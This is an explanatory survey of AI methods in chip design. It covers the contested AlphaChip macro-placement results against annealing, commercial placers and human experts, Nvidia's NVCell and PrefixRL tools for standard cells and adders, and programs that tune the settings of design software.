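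In the updated study, the team used Google's compiled program to calculate every final proxy cost. It released its data and scripts, although the 12 nm process remains confidential. It also checked its set-up on Google's published Ariane, where its two versions of AlphaChip reached proxy costs of 0.772 and 0.761, slightly better than the 0.787 Google had reported. A basic mistake in running the code is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

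TILOS's *Our Progress*, a chronology of the replication project, records that a June 2022 release of Google's code revealed an undocumented input. Before AlphaChip began, the program that groups standard cells used their approximate positions, which came from commercial synthesis software. Critics suspected that the commercial software had already done some of the placement. In the 2023 study, using these positions shortened the wires by up to 10%.

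Goldie and colleagues replied that Google used the positions only to balance cluster sizes. They said the critics had created useless clusters by putting every component at a single point. When Google left out the step on a TPU block, wirelength fell by about 1% and timing became very slightly worse. The updated assessment supports Google on this point. On the 7 nm Ariane, Cheng and colleagues tried three artificial sets of positions and one run with no positions, and all four layouts had shorter wires than the one that used the commercial positions. The omission made the 2021 work harder to repeat, but it probably does not explain AlphaChip's performance.

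### Annealing that copies its best layouts

The updated study also strengthened the opposition. In 2023 the team had run 320 separate annealing processes and kept the best layout. A process that went wrong early could waste more than 12 hours on a poor arrangement. The new version follows a 1994 method called go-with-the-winners, which moves computing from the worst layouts to the best ones during the run:

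1. The program starts 80 annealing processes. Half begin with the macros in a spiral around the edge of the block, and half with the macros packed together from one corner.
2. Each process performs ordinary simulated annealing on its own for a tenth of the run.
3. The program picks the eight layouts with the lowest proxy costs and makes ten copies of each, replacing the other layouts.
4. The 80 processes continue independently until the next comparison. There are nine comparisons in all.

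The ten copies of a layout soon differ because each undergoes different random changes, so the program has ten chances to improve each promising arrangement. It can still discard an arrangement that looks poor early on but would have become excellent, which is one reason to keep eight layouts instead of one.

The new program needed a quarter of the processors that the 2023 version did. On the three 45 nm designs, it improved the proxy cost by 9% on average and by 26% at best, but it did worse on one design. Unlike AlphaChip, it gives the same layout every time it runs with the same settings.

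### Nine cases, seven ways of placing macros

Cheng and colleagues used three open designs: Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool Group, which has 324 macros and more than 2.5 million standard cells. They prepared each for the 45 nm, 12 nm and 7 nm processes, for nine cases in total.

They compared annealing, RePlAce, Cadence's commercial placer, human experts and three versions of AlphaChip: one trained from scratch, one fine-tuned from Google's model and one fine-tuned from their own model. The experts came from IBM Research, ETH Zurich and the University of California San Diego. Pre-training its own model took so long that the team tested it only on Ariane. After the macros were in place, commercial software positioned the standard cells, built the clock network, routed the wires and measured the finished layout.

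Two of the measurements, worst negative slack and total negative slack, concern timing. Slack is the time a signal has to spare before its deadline, and it is negative if the signal arrives late. Suppose three signals have slacks of −50, −20 and +30 picoseconds. The worst negative slack is −50, and the total negative slack is −70, because only the late signals count. For both measurements, a value closer to zero is better. Google's 2021 results list them as worst delay and total delay, without the minus sign.

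The results for BlackParrot at 45 nm show how much the methods differed:

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire (m) | Worst slack (ps) | Total negative slack (ns) | Computing (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | −205 | −1,203 | 19,068 |
| AlphaChip fine-tuned | 0.970 | 33.2 | −230 | −1,487 | 21,507 |
| Annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | −230 | −3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | −191 | −868 | 0.31 |
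| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | −144 | −356 | 2.64 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | −97 | −322 | Not applicable |

A CPU-hour is one hour on one ordinary processor. The team counted each graphics processor as ten ordinary ones, following Google's 2021 paper, so AlphaChip's eight graphics processors and 256 collecting programs count as 336 ordinary processors. Fine-tuning ran for 64 hours and so used about 21,500 CPU-hours, 24 times as many as annealing and more than 8,000 times as many as the commercial placer. At the cloud prices the team quotes, fine-tuning AlphaChip on BlackParrot would cost about $2,100 and annealing about $36.

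These totals include the extra rounds that Cheng and colleagues added to answer the complaint about stopping early. Even if half the rounds had been enough, AlphaChip would have used about 12 times as much computing as annealing. The totals for AlphaChip and annealing exclude the computing that commercial software used to place the standard cells afterwards, whereas the commercial placer's time includes a placement of those cells.

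Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases, and AlphaChip had the lowest in the other three, the three versions of MemPool Group. To keep each run under 12 hours, the team gave annealing only a quarter as many rounds on MemPool Group as on Ariane, so more time might have closed the gap. Annealing also used less wire than fine-tuned AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases.

AlphaChip did better on total negative slack. Cheng and colleagues write that the fine-tuned version beat annealing in six of the nine cases, although their results table shows five. Either way, the margin is too small to mean much, because timing varies greatly from run to run. On the 7 nm Ariane, for example, AlphaChip scored −105 nanoseconds and annealing −141. But when the team repeated annealing with ten different random starts, −141 was its worst result, and five of the ten runs beat AlphaChip's score.

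Human experts beat AlphaChip more consistently. In five of the six cases with the two larger designs, their layouts were better than the fine-tuned version's on wirelength, area, power and both timing measures. In the sixth, they were worse only on standard-cell area, by less than 0.1%. The human layouts also had less total negative slack in all three Ariane cases, although they used more wire in two of them.

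The commercial placer used less wire than AlphaChip in every case and had less total negative slack in six. Goldie and colleagues had objected to such comparisons because the vendor might have improved its software after AlphaChip came out, perhaps by using Google's ideas. Cheng's team therefore tested the placer's 2019 version on the 7 nm Ariane. It used 13% less wire than fine-tuned AlphaChip but had worse total negative slack. A newer version of RePlAce than the one Google had used also beat AlphaChip on total negative slack in five cases and on wirelength in six.

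The team tested larger blocks by joining two and then four copies of Google's 7 nm Ariane. On the largest block, which had 532 macros, AlphaChip took 189 hours and annealing took 10, and annealing's wirelength was 12% shorter. Training from scratch failed on this block, so pre-training made AlphaChip usable at that size. AlphaChip's quality also declined slightly less than annealing's as the block grew. With four copies, AlphaChip's wirelength was 3.7% more than four times its wirelength on the original block, compared with 6.4% for annealing.

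The study's published comparison leaves out the version of AlphaChip that uses DREAMPlace, so it does not show how well AlphaChip performs in the form that Goldie and colleagues, its developers, recommend. Cheng and colleagues used the older force-directed program in their main comparison because they wanted to test the method in the 2021 paper. They also ran the DREAMPlace version on three designs at a reviewer's request, but the reviewers later advised them to leave out those results, which appear only on the project's website.

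### Why a lower proxy cost may not give a better chip

In the BlackParrot table, annealing has the best proxy cost but the worst total negative slack, while the human experts have the worst proxy cost and the best timing. One design could be an exception, so Cheng and colleagues also tested how well the proxy cost predicts final quality among 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7 nm Ariane.

They used Kendall's rank correlation. Thirty layouts make 435 pairs. For each pair, one checks whether the layout with the lower proxy cost also has the better final result:

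correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A correlation of 1 means that the two orders agree on every pair, and 0 means that they agree on half of them, as they would by chance. If there are no ties, 0.40 means that they agree on 70% of pairs.

| Final measure | Correlation with proxy cost | Share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Wirelength | 0.40 | 70% |
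| Power | 0.32 | 66% |
| Total negative slack | 0.09 | 55% |
| Area | 0.06 | 53% |
| Worst slack | 0.05 | 53% |

The proxy cost therefore helps somewhat in choosing a layout with short wires and low power, but it is little better than chance for choosing one with good timing. This is unsurprising because the proxy cost does not measure timing. Markov argues that any improvement in timing from AlphaChip must be largely accidental.

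The 2023 study included a similar test. Goldie and colleagues pointed out in reply that most of its correlations were positive, and that language models also learn from a noisy signal when they predict the next word. They also criticised the test for using a single design and excluding layouts with high proxy costs. Both criticisms also apply to the new test, which covers only layouts with a proxy cost below 1.0. Including terrible layouts would probably have raised the correlation, because crowded layouts with very long wires do badly on every measure.

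Late in training, AlphaChip chooses among layouts that are already fairly good, and there the proxy cost gives little guidance. Any system trained on a quick estimate can have this problem. Training on the estimate may be enough for the system to learn to avoid terrible answers, but further training may improve the score without improving the product. A more powerful learning method would not help, because it would only find lower values of the same estimate. Developers can instead improve the estimate, or they can generate many candidates and fully evaluate the best few, although full evaluation takes much longer.

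### Google's production use as evidence

The strongest evidence for AlphaChip is that Google kept using it for a growing number of TPU blocks. Goldie and colleagues argue that a company would not weaken a project worth billions of dollars to support a research paper. This is a good argument that the layouts met Google's standards, but much weaker evidence that AlphaChip beats annealing, because Google has not published a comparison in which the same engineers used a well-tuned annealing program on the same blocks.

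Markov offers other explanations for the TPU layouts. Most chips have some blocks that do not limit the chip's speed, and a company can safely try its own software on those. Google could also have run AlphaChip many times with different settings and kept the best layout. Both are possible, but he has no direct evidence for either. The rising number of blocks also makes it less likely that AlphaChip was only an experiment.

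Google's blind comparison of May 2020 addresses the question more directly. AlphaChip beat two commercial placers on most blocks, but the lawsuit alleges that Google had obtained better results from commercial tools before it submitted the 2021 paper. Google has not published the measurements from the comparison, so outsiders cannot resolve the contradiction.

Both sides' measurements could also be correct. Google pre-trained AlphaChip on TPU blocks and then used it on other TPU blocks, which probably resemble one another. BlackParrot and MemPool Group are different kinds of design from TPU blocks. Markov himself suggests that AlphaChip might be useful when a company repeatedly revises the same design. If so, AlphaChip could work well at Google and still be a poor choice for a company that designs one unfamiliar chip.

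A fair test would use several dozen blocks from recent commercial chips made in a 5 nm or newer process. AlphaChip would use DREAMPlace and train first on older blocks from the same companies. The test would compare it with go-with-the-winners annealing, current commercial placers and the companies' own engineers. Each program would run several times on every block, both with equal computing power and with as much as its developers wanted. An independent group would then route all the layouts with the same software, and engineers would compare the final power, performance and area without knowing who or what had produced each layout.

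Such a test would need chip companies to share confidential designs and software vendors to allow publication. Vendor permission is easier to get than it was in 2020, since Cadence has let Cheng's team publish its results and scripts. So far, the public evidence favours the older methods on open designs, but the question remains open for Google's own chips until someone runs such a test.

### Learned placement after AlphaChip

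Researchers have built many more learned placers since 2021, but most have not been tested this way either. Cheng and colleagues found that papers on reinforcement learning for placement usually report results on old contest circuits and do not measure PPA after routing. According to *RollPlace* (2026), the usual test circuits have hundreds of macros and tens of thousands of standard cells, far fewer than leading industrial chips. Markov cites a 2024 benchmark from China that did measure final quality on 20 circuits, seven of which had macros. In that benchmark, RePlAce, DREAMPlace and other optimisation methods beat the learned ones.

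Much of the recent work tries to replace or correct the proxy cost. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) train their system to imitate the judgement of human experts. Experts know many useful rules that are hard to write as a formula, such as how to avoid awkward gaps between macros, so the team has a program infer from finished layouts what makes a good one.

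An expert's layout shows where the macros ended up, but not the decisions that led there. The team assumes that the expert placed the macros one at a time in a fixed order, which turns a layout with 133 macros into 133 decisions. At each step, the expert's position serves as the good choice and a random legal position as the bad one. A neural network, called the reward model, gives each position a score r. One version of the training raises

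log σ(r(expert) − r(random)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

If both positions score the same, σ is 0.5. If the expert's position scores 2 points higher, σ is about 0.88. Training therefore pushes the expert position's score above the random position's. A penalty keeps the scores from growing too large. A second version learns from the whole sequence of decisions instead of from pairs. In both versions, a reinforcement learning program then learns to place macros where the reward model gives high scores.

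The team collected 50 expert-assisted layouts of a single design from each of two benchmark sets. It then tested how often the reward model scored the expert's position above several random ones. On superblue1, a contest circuit from 2015, the version trained on pairs was right almost every time, while a reward based on wirelength was right 12% of the time. But the version trained on pairs had largely memorised its examples, and on superblue18, a circuit it had not been trained on, it fell to 9%, no better than guessing. The version trained on sequences had learned something that carried over to the new circuit, where it was right 38% of the time.

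Placement quality followed a similar pattern. On seven unfamiliar circuits from the 2015 contest, the version trained on sequences had the best average rank for wirelength, congestion and total negative slack. Its wires were on average about 15% shorter than those of a recent version of DREAMPlace. It did less well on worst slack, and DREAMPlace was better on some circuits. On five other unfamiliar designs, DREAMPlace ranked higher than the new system for wirelength but lower for timing.

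Despite the paper's title, these results do not show expert-level placement. Even on superblue1, the design it had learned from, the sequence version used 12% more wire than the experts and had about a third more total negative slack, although it had less congestion in one direction. Chen and colleagues do not report expert results for the seven unfamiliar contest circuits or the five other designs, and they did not compare their system with annealing or a commercial placer. Their system did outperform an earlier one that used the same policy network but learned from wirelength, which shows that a better reward can help.

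*EGGPlacer* (2026) describes a different approach, a diffusion model, which starts with random positions and gradually turns them into an orderly layout. During this process, EGGPlacer measures the physical quality of the unfinished layout and uses the result to guide the next changes, instead of scoring only the finished layout.

*See it to Place it* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that can interpret images, to guide a specialised placer called ChiPFormer. ChiPFormer still chooses the positions, but the guidance leads it to better layouts. For the final evaluation, the researchers fixed the macros and let DREAMPlace arrange only the standard cells. When DREAMPlace could also move the macros, it changed many of their positions substantially, which made it hard to tell how much of the final quality came from the learned placer.

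## 2020 to 2026: learned tools for standard cells, adders and software settings

AlphaChip learns from a proxy cost because a full evaluation of one block takes many hours. Programs can score smaller jobs more directly. Most standard cells have at most a few dozen transistors, so a program can usually lay one out and check it against the factory's rules within minutes. Synthesis software can measure an adder, the circuit that adds two numbers, in about half a minute. Nvidia, which designs graphics processors (GPUs), built learned tools for both jobs, NVCell for standard cells and PrefixRL for adders. Other programs search for good settings for existing design software. They need slow evaluations of whole designs, but far fewer than AlphaChip would need.

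### Laying out a standard cell

Every manufacturing process needs its own library of standard cells because transistor sizes and wiring rules differ between processes. A library has thousands of cells, and large chip companies often have whole teams to design them, according to *NVCell* (Ren, Fojtik and Khailany, 2021). The cells share one height, so designers try to make each one as narrow as possible. In 2023 engineers still did most of this work by hand and needed a few months for a library, according to the slides for *NVCell 2* (Ho, Ho and colleagues).

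A simple cell has two rows of transistors, one for each of the two types (P and N) that digital circuits use. Each transistor has a gate, which switches it on and off, and a terminal on either side of the gate. If the facing terminals of two neighbouring transistors carry the same signal, the transistors can share one terminal. Otherwise the row needs a gap between them.

A NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when its inputs A and B are both 1, shows why the order matters. In its N row, A's transistor connects ground to an internal wire X, and B's transistor connects X to the output. In the order ground–A–X–B–output, the transistors share X and the cell is two columns wide. If the designer flips B's transistor, the output terminal faces X and the cell grows to three columns. The best arrangement is easy to find for a NAND gate, which has only four transistors, but the storage cells in one of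 Nvidia's later tests had between 32 and 60 transistors.

NVCell places the transistors by simulated annealing. It swaps them, moves them along the row or flips them, and scores each layout on the cell's width, any broken placement rules and an estimate of how hard the wiring will be. The simplest estimate counts how many wires would cross each column, but it can't detect when a layout has enough room for the wires and still leaves a terminal that they can't reach. Ren and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether the wiring would succeed. It was right more than 92% of the time on cells outside its training set, and with it NVCell finished another 9.5% of the cells. The network is slow, so NVCell uses it only near the end of the annealing.

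A genetic algorithm then wires the cell. This kind of program keeps a population of candidate answers and breeds new ones from the best:

1. NVCell creates a set of candidate wirings, connecting the pairs of terminals in a different random order each time.
2. It takes two candidates, combines stretches of wire from both and makes some random changes.
3. It reconnects any terminals that these changes have cut off.
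4. A reinforcement learning program tries to repair the places where the new wiring breaks the factory's rules.
5. If no violations remain, NVCell stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidates with the fewest violations and unconnected terminals, and breeds again.

The repair program works only on the lowest layer of metal, which has the most difficult rules. Its input is a map of the existing wires, the violations and the places where it may add metal. At each turn it adds one small piece. Extra metal can fix a violation, for example by lengthening a wire that is too short to be legal. Each piece brings a small penalty and each drop in the number of violations brings a large reward, so the program learns to make repairs with little metal.

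Ren and colleagues chose reinforcement learning mainly because it does not need the rules written as formulas. A separate checking program finds the violations, and the repair program learns from the number of them. Some older methods hand the whole problem to a mathematical solver, so engineers have to write every rule as an equation or inequality and redo much of that work for a new process. Solvers are still in use, and *An Extended Study of Gear-Ratio-Aware Standard Cell Layout Generation for DTCO Exploration* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that places the transistors and routes the wires together.

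The team trained the repair program on a single storage cell, and it worked on every other cell they tried. A violation depends only on nearby wires, and the random wirings of one cell already contain most of the local patterns that occur in others. Learned placers for whole blocks lack this advantage because a good position for a macro depends on the entire netlist.

Nvidia also trained a program to place the transistors, because annealing could take more than an hour on a complicated cell. The program places one pair at a time, from left to right, and Nvidia trained it on annealing's layouts of 90% of the library. On the other 10%, it took only seconds and matched annealing's width for 84% of cells, though its cells were 1.3% wider on average. More training on each cell raised the share of matches to 91%.

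### How many cells NVCell can finish

Ren and colleagues tested NVCell on more than 1,000 cells from an industrial library, all simple cells with a single pair of rows. It finished 92% of them without a violation. Of the finished cells, 15% were narrower than the library's versions, fewer than 2% were wider and the rest were the same width. In 2022, Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, put the share of smaller cells at 12%, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU-powered AI is creating chips with 'better than human design'*.

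The library is a demanding baseline because it came from industry. But Ren and colleagues acknowledge that its designers had not tried to make every cell as narrow as possible, so some of NVCell's 15% may come from cells that nobody had tried to minimise. Still, the team found useful savings in some important arithmetic and storage cells. Most cells took between a few seconds and a few minutes, and the largest took a couple of hours.

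In 2020 an early form of *NVCell* produced competitive layouts for just over 75% of the cells in a library. Ho and colleagues report that the 2023 version, NVCell 2, finished 98.9% of more than 1,000 cells and made 13.9% of them smaller.

Engineers design the remaining cells by hand. In December 2021 Dally told a conference that NVCell let the team concentrate on "a few challenging cells", according to Merritt's *Silicon Express Lanes*, on Nvidia's own blog. These tend to be large storage cells, and newer processes make them harder to design because they leave fewer tracks for the wires and impose more rules.

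Ho and Ren (2024), in *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization*, tried to automate some of this remaining work. They tested 17 complicated storage cells in a 2 nm process and varied only the step that decides which transistors NVCell should keep together as a group. Their earlier method used a neural network for this step. The new one used GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, and gave it advice from human designers, a description of the current layout and small programs for examining the circuit. They also tried simulated annealing.

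| What chose the groups | Cells finished, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Network trained on 124 layouts from the 2 nm process | 13 |
| Network trained on 512 layouts from an older 5 nm process | 16 |
| Annealing, starting from the 2 nm network's groups | 10 |
| Annealing, starting from the 5 nm network's groups | 13 |
| GPT-3.5, starting from either network's groups | 17 |

The 2 nm network did worse than the 5 nm one, probably because a new process has few finished layouts to learn from. Results were worse still with annealing, which optimised a quick score that counts how many terminals and gates the transistors in a group could share. That score is a poor guide to whether the wires will fit. GPT-3.5 used the same score but also had the designers' advice and the layout. For cells that already had a finished layout, its groups reduced the area by just under 5% on average. The test covered only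 17 cells, and GPT-3.5 had ten attempts at each, but it finished cells that Nvidia's specialised tools had failed to finish.

Language models have since sped up other parts of the job. *TOPCELL* (2026) trains one to choose the best way to connect a cell's transistors (its topology) from several equivalent options. The reward in training is based on the layouts that actual placement and routing produce. Adding the model to an open-source layout program made the program 86 times as fast on average, with layouts of comparable quality. The model was trained on three-input 2 nm cells and also worked on more complicated 7 nm cells.

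### From ten months to one night

In March 2026 Dally said that moving a library of 2,500 to 3,000 cells to a new process used to take eight people at Nvidia about ten months, and that NVCell now does it in one night on one GPU. PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised* quotes him as saying that the new cells match or beat the human designs in size, power and delay.

In calendar time, this is a step speedup of about 300. The labour saved is up to 80 person-months, or a little over half a working day per cell. Nvidia's actual saving depends heavily on whether NVCell can finish the last few per cent of the library. Suppose a library has 2,750 cells and each cell NVCell can't finish takes an engineer the average time. If NVCell finishes 92%, engineers still have to design 220 cells, which takes more than six person-months. If it finishes 98.9%, they have about 30 left, which takes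 less than one. Both labour estimates are probably too low, because the leftover cells are the hard ones.

Dally's account omits the leftover cells, the years of work that went into NVCell and the effort of preparing it for each new set of rules. Nvidia has published careful comparisons of cell width but none of labour, so Dally is the only source for the ten months. The figure is at least consistent with his 2021 description of months of work for a team of ten being reduced to a couple of days. The speed is also plausible. To produce 2,750 cells in twelve hours, NVCell would need to finish one every 16 seconds, and the 2021 version, written in a slow programming language, already finished some cells in seconds.

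### Adders and prefix graphs

NVCell mainly speeds up an existing task. PrefixRL takes days to design a type of circuit that existing software can supply immediately, but PrefixRL's version is better.

An adder has to handle carries. In the sum 0111 + 0001 (7 + 1), the rightmost column produces a carry. The next two columns each contain a single 1, so they pass the carry along to the leftmost column, giving 1000, or 8. The simplest adder works through the columns one at a time, so in a 64-column sum the last column may have to wait for all the others.

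Faster adders work out in advance how groups of columns will treat a carry. Each column either generates a carry, passes on any carry from the right, or stops it. Two neighbouring columns together also do one of these things. If the left column generates or stops a carry, so does the pair. If the left column passes carries on, the pair does whatever the right column does. A small circuit can therefore merge the descriptions of two columns into one, and further circuits can merge the results.

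Number the columns of a 4-bit adder from 0 on the right to 3 on the left. Let x₀ to x₃ describe the single columns, and write ∘ for a merge. The adder needs a description of columns 0 to 1, of columns 0 to 2 and of columns 0 to 3, called y₁, y₂ and y₃. It can compute them in a chain:

y₁ = x₁ ∘ x₀, then y₂ = x₂ ∘ y₁, then y₃ = x₃ ∘ y₂

This takes three merges, one after another. It can also merge columns 3 and 2 while it is still working on columns 1 and 0:

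y₁ = x₁ ∘ x₀ and z = x₃ ∘ x₂, then y₂ = x₂ ∘ y₁ and y₃ = z ∘ y₁

This takes four merges but only two steps, so the adder is larger and usually faster. A prefix graph is a diagram of such a plan, with one node for each merge and lines showing which results feed into it. *PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) labels each node by the highest and lowest columns it covers, so z is node (3,2).

Every 4-bit graph must contain the nodes for y₁, y₂ and y₃. Nodes (2,1), (3,1) and (3,2) are optional, and seven of their eight possible combinations work. The exception is (3,1) by itself, because a merge that covers columns 3 to 1 needs a second node to supply part of its input. A 32-bit adder has 465 optional nodes and up to 2^465 combinations, or about 10^140. A 64-bit adder has 1,953 optional nodes and up to 10^588 combinations.

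Engineers have known good regular patterns for decades, such as the Sklansky adder of 1960, which uses the fewest possible steps. But the number of steps is only a rough guide to speed. A node that feeds many others is slowed by the extra wiring it drives, and synthesis software can speed up a slow gate by replacing it with a larger one. The best graph therefore depends on how the software implements it.

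### How PrefixRL learns

PrefixRL starts each round of practice from the simple chain or the Sklansky adder. At each turn it adds or deletes one optional node. If the change leaves a merge without an input, the program adds the missing node, so the graph always describes a working adder. For example, when PrefixRL adds (3,1) to the 4-bit chain, the program also adds (2,1).

The reward has two parts, the reduction in area and the reduction in delay. To measure them, the system turns each graph into a circuit of logic gates and runs synthesis software on it. The software can make the same circuit smaller or faster, so Roy and colleagues run it with four delay targets and draw a smooth curve through the results. A weight determines how much a reduction in delay counts compared with a reduction in area. The team trained agents with 15 different weights to get a range of adders, from small and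 slow to large and fast.

PrefixRL uses a method called Q-learning. A neural network looks at the graph and predicts, for every possible addition or deletion, how much the area and delay will improve from then on. Improvements count for less the later they come, by a factor of 0.75 for each turn. Suppose that adding a node makes the circuit 2 units larger but opens the way to two deletions that save 3 units each. The value of adding it is

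−2 + 0.75 × 3 + 0.75² × 3 ≈ 1.9,

so the program should add the node, although the immediate effect is bad. Most of the time it picks the change with the best predicted value, and early in training it also makes many random changes so that it will discover new designs.

One evaluation of a 64-bit adder takes about 35 seconds. Training used half a million turns, which would have taken a single synthesis process more than six months. Roy and colleagues cut this to about five days by spreading the work over 192 synthesis processes and storing the results in case the same graph came up again.

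Nvidia's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a much larger total for the 64-bit case, more than 32,000 GPU-hours, with 256 CPUs supporting each GPU. The paper's five-day run used 14 GPUs, or about 1,700 GPU-hours, so the larger figure probably covers many agents. If the ratio of CPUs to GPUs held throughout, synthesis used about 8 million CPU-hours, several hundred times as many as fine-tuning AlphaChip on BlackParrot. That much computation is easier to justify for an adder than for a layout, because a layout serves one block, while a company can use a good adder thousands of times on a chip and keep it for the next one.

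### How much better the adders are

PrefixRL's advantage depends on what it is compared with and on how fast the adder has to be. Each comparison in this table is between two adders with the same delay.

| Adder | Compared with | Area saved |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, open 45 nm library | Regular patterns, annealing and a pruned search | 2–8% for most delays, 16% at best |
| 64-bit, open 45 nm library | Regular patterns and 1,100 adders from a search guided by machine learning | 12–20% in the middle range, 30% at best |
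| 64-bit, commercial software | The software's own adder | 25% at best |

The last result, which Nvidia reported after the paper came out, is the most relevant to a chip company because its engineers would otherwise use commercial software. In the paper, Roy and colleagues took seven adders that PrefixRL had designed with open software for the 45 nm library and rebuilt them with commercial software in an 8 nm process. The rebuilt adders were still smaller and faster than the commercial ones, except at the shortest delay tested, so an engineer who needed the fastest possible adder would have done better with the commercial one.

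Most adders do not need to be that fast. Dally said in 2026 that Nvidia uses PrefixRL to find an adder that "barely meets timing" and is otherwise as small and efficient as possible. He called the results "totally bizarre designs" and said they were 20% or 30% better than human ones. In his 2023 slides, *GPUs, Deep Learning, and Chip Design*, he instead gave the gain in speed for a fixed area. The delay of a 64-bit adder of 51 square micrometres fell from 550 to 320 picoseconds.

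Nvidia has put the designs into production in its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100 and contains nearly 13,000 circuits designed by AI. The post shows a 64-bit adder with an area of 31.4 square micrometres. If all 13,000 circuits were that size, they would cover about 0.4 of the chip's roughly 800 square millimetres. Making them 25% smaller would hardly change the size of the chip, so any large benefit would have to come from speed or power. Nvidia does not say how much faster or more efficient the whole GPU became.

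Roy and colleagues also trained some agents without real synthesis, using a simple formula that counts each node as one unit of area and estimates its delay from the number of nodes it feeds. These agents beat simulated annealing on the formula, with 11.7% less area at the shortest delay. But after synthesis, their adders were worse than the Sklansky pattern from 1960. The agents trained on real synthesis runs produced the best circuits. AlphaChip has the same problem, because its proxy cost is only weakly linked to timing. PrefixRL avoids it only because an adder is small enough to evaluate with real synthesis half a million times.

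This experiment does not show how much of PrefixRL's advantage came from reinforcement learning. The annealing results came from an earlier study that had also scored designs with a formula, while PrefixRL learned from the much better scores that real synthesis provides. Roy and colleagues argue that annealing could not use real synthesis because its trials must run one after another. The later tests of AlphaChip used a form of annealing that runs 80 processes at once and copies its best layouts, which might overcome much of that difficulty. A comparison that gave both methods the same number of synthesis runs would settle the question.

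Other researchers have applied the approach to different circuits. *RL-MUL* (2023) uses reinforcement learning to design multipliers. A multiplier produces many rows of partial results, as in long multiplication on paper. Its most critical part, a large network called a compressor tree, reduces these to two rows, which a final adder sums.

### Searching for the best settings

Few companies can train a system like PrefixRL for every circuit they design. A cheaper option is to find better settings for existing design software.

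Synthesis, placement and routing programs have many settings, including switches, numerical limits and choices between methods. According to *CROP* (2025), different combinations often give drastically different power, performance and area on a large design. Engineers traditionally find good combinations by trial and error, and each run takes hours or even days. Twelve settings with five values each allow 244 million combinations. Experienced engineers know which few are worth trying, and tuning programs are meant to learn this from the results of earlier runs.

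The program runs the design software with a few combinations of settings and measures the finished circuits. It uses the results to predict how other combinations would do, runs the software with a promising one and updates its predictions. It repeats this until it reaches the target or runs out of time.

Many tuning programs choose the next combination by Bayesian optimisation, which predicts a result for each combination and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Suppose the best circuit so far uses 50 milliwatts. The program predicts 50 for combination A, give or take 1, and 52 for combination B, give or take 5. One simple rule subtracts the uncertainty from the prediction, which gives 49 for A and 47 for B. The program therefore tries B, which has the worse prediction but might turn out much better. If B uses 46 milliwatts, the program will try similar combinations next, but if it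 uses 56, the program will raise its power predictions for those combinations. *CAD Tool Design Space Exploration via Bayesian Optimization* (2019) found Bayesian optimisation efficient for tuning the software that synthesises and lays out circuits.

The two largest vendors of design software soon introduced their own tuning programs, Synopsys with DSO.ai in 2020 and Cadence with Cerebrus in 2021. OpenROAD, a free set of layout programs, has an equivalent called AutoTuner. Accounts differ on how the commercial products work. *ORFS-agent* (2025) says they use Bayesian optimisation, while Dally's 2023 slides say they use reinforcement learning to choose software options, design constraints and cell libraries. The products may well combine several methods.

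Dally also complained in his slides that the commercial products are slow, need massive computing power and do not show how they work. He was introducing AutoDMP, a rival from Nvidia, so he was not a neutral judge, but the complaint about computing is easy to understand. If a run takes ten hours, 200 runs in a row take 83 days. A company that runs 20 at a time can finish in just over four days, but the program has only nine chances to learn from its results instead of 199.

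AutoDMP gets round this by tuning a faster program. It uses Bayesian optimisation to adjust the settings of DREAMPlace, the placer that runs on graphics processors. One setting is where the components start. DREAMPlace may produce quite different layouts depending on whether they all start in the centre of the block or in its upper right corner, and AutoDMP can try many starting positions quickly.

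A tuning program can also save runs by learning from earlier designs. *Machine Learning for Electronic Design Automation* describes a system by Kwon and colleagues that works like the recommendations in an online shop. It learns from the results of past projects which settings suited which kinds of circuit, then suggests several combinations for a new one. *CROP* cites evidence that similar designs have similar best settings, and uses a language model to find the earlier circuits most like the new one.

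*ORFS-agent* replaces the Bayesian optimiser with a general-purpose language model that can run OpenROAD, read the results and choose the next settings. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation uses no knowledge of circuits unless someone builds it in, requires a single explicit formula for quality, and works poorly with many settings. A language model might do better on all three. *ORFS-agent* compares its model with AutoTuner on six test cases, measuring wirelength and clock speed. Letting the model look up additional information gave better results after 200 runs but worse ones after 600, which suggests that extra knowledge helps mostly at the start.

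### What a tuning program should have to beat

A customer of DSO.ai or Cerebrus might find that its chip uses 10% less power than before. That is impressive if the earlier result came from months of expert tuning, but if it came from the software's default settings, a good engineer might have achieved the same 10% in a week. A figure from a vendor or its customer is hard to interpret unless it comes with a description of the baseline.

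Luck also affects the results, because small changes to the settings can shift the final timing or power unpredictably, much as annealing's timing on Ariane varied from one random start to another. Suppose these shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%. The best of 200 runs will then be about 5.5% better than the average run, even if the program has learned nothing. The customer can still manufacture that layout and get the full 5.5% improvement, but a much simpler program that picked settings at random would have found one just as good.

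Published studies should compare a tuning program with random search, an expert and other tuning programs, give each the same number of runs, and report how much computing each used. AutoTuner is useful for this because it is free, and researchers can run it on public designs and publish everything.

### How far AI is from designing a whole GPU

At the same event in March 2026, Dally said he would love to ask for a new GPU, go skiing for a couple of days and find it finished when he came back, but that this was a long way off, according to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026). If it happens, he expects a master program to coordinate many specialised ones, which would negotiate over the design much as engineers do in meetings.

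*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a summary of a talk Dally gave in Singapore, puts the effort of designing a new GPU at 3,000 person-years. The 80 person-months for a cell library are about 0.2% of that, so a great deal of work remains. Nvidia also uses AI to explore possible architectures, and it has trained a language model called ChipNeMo on its own design documents to answer junior engineers' questions.

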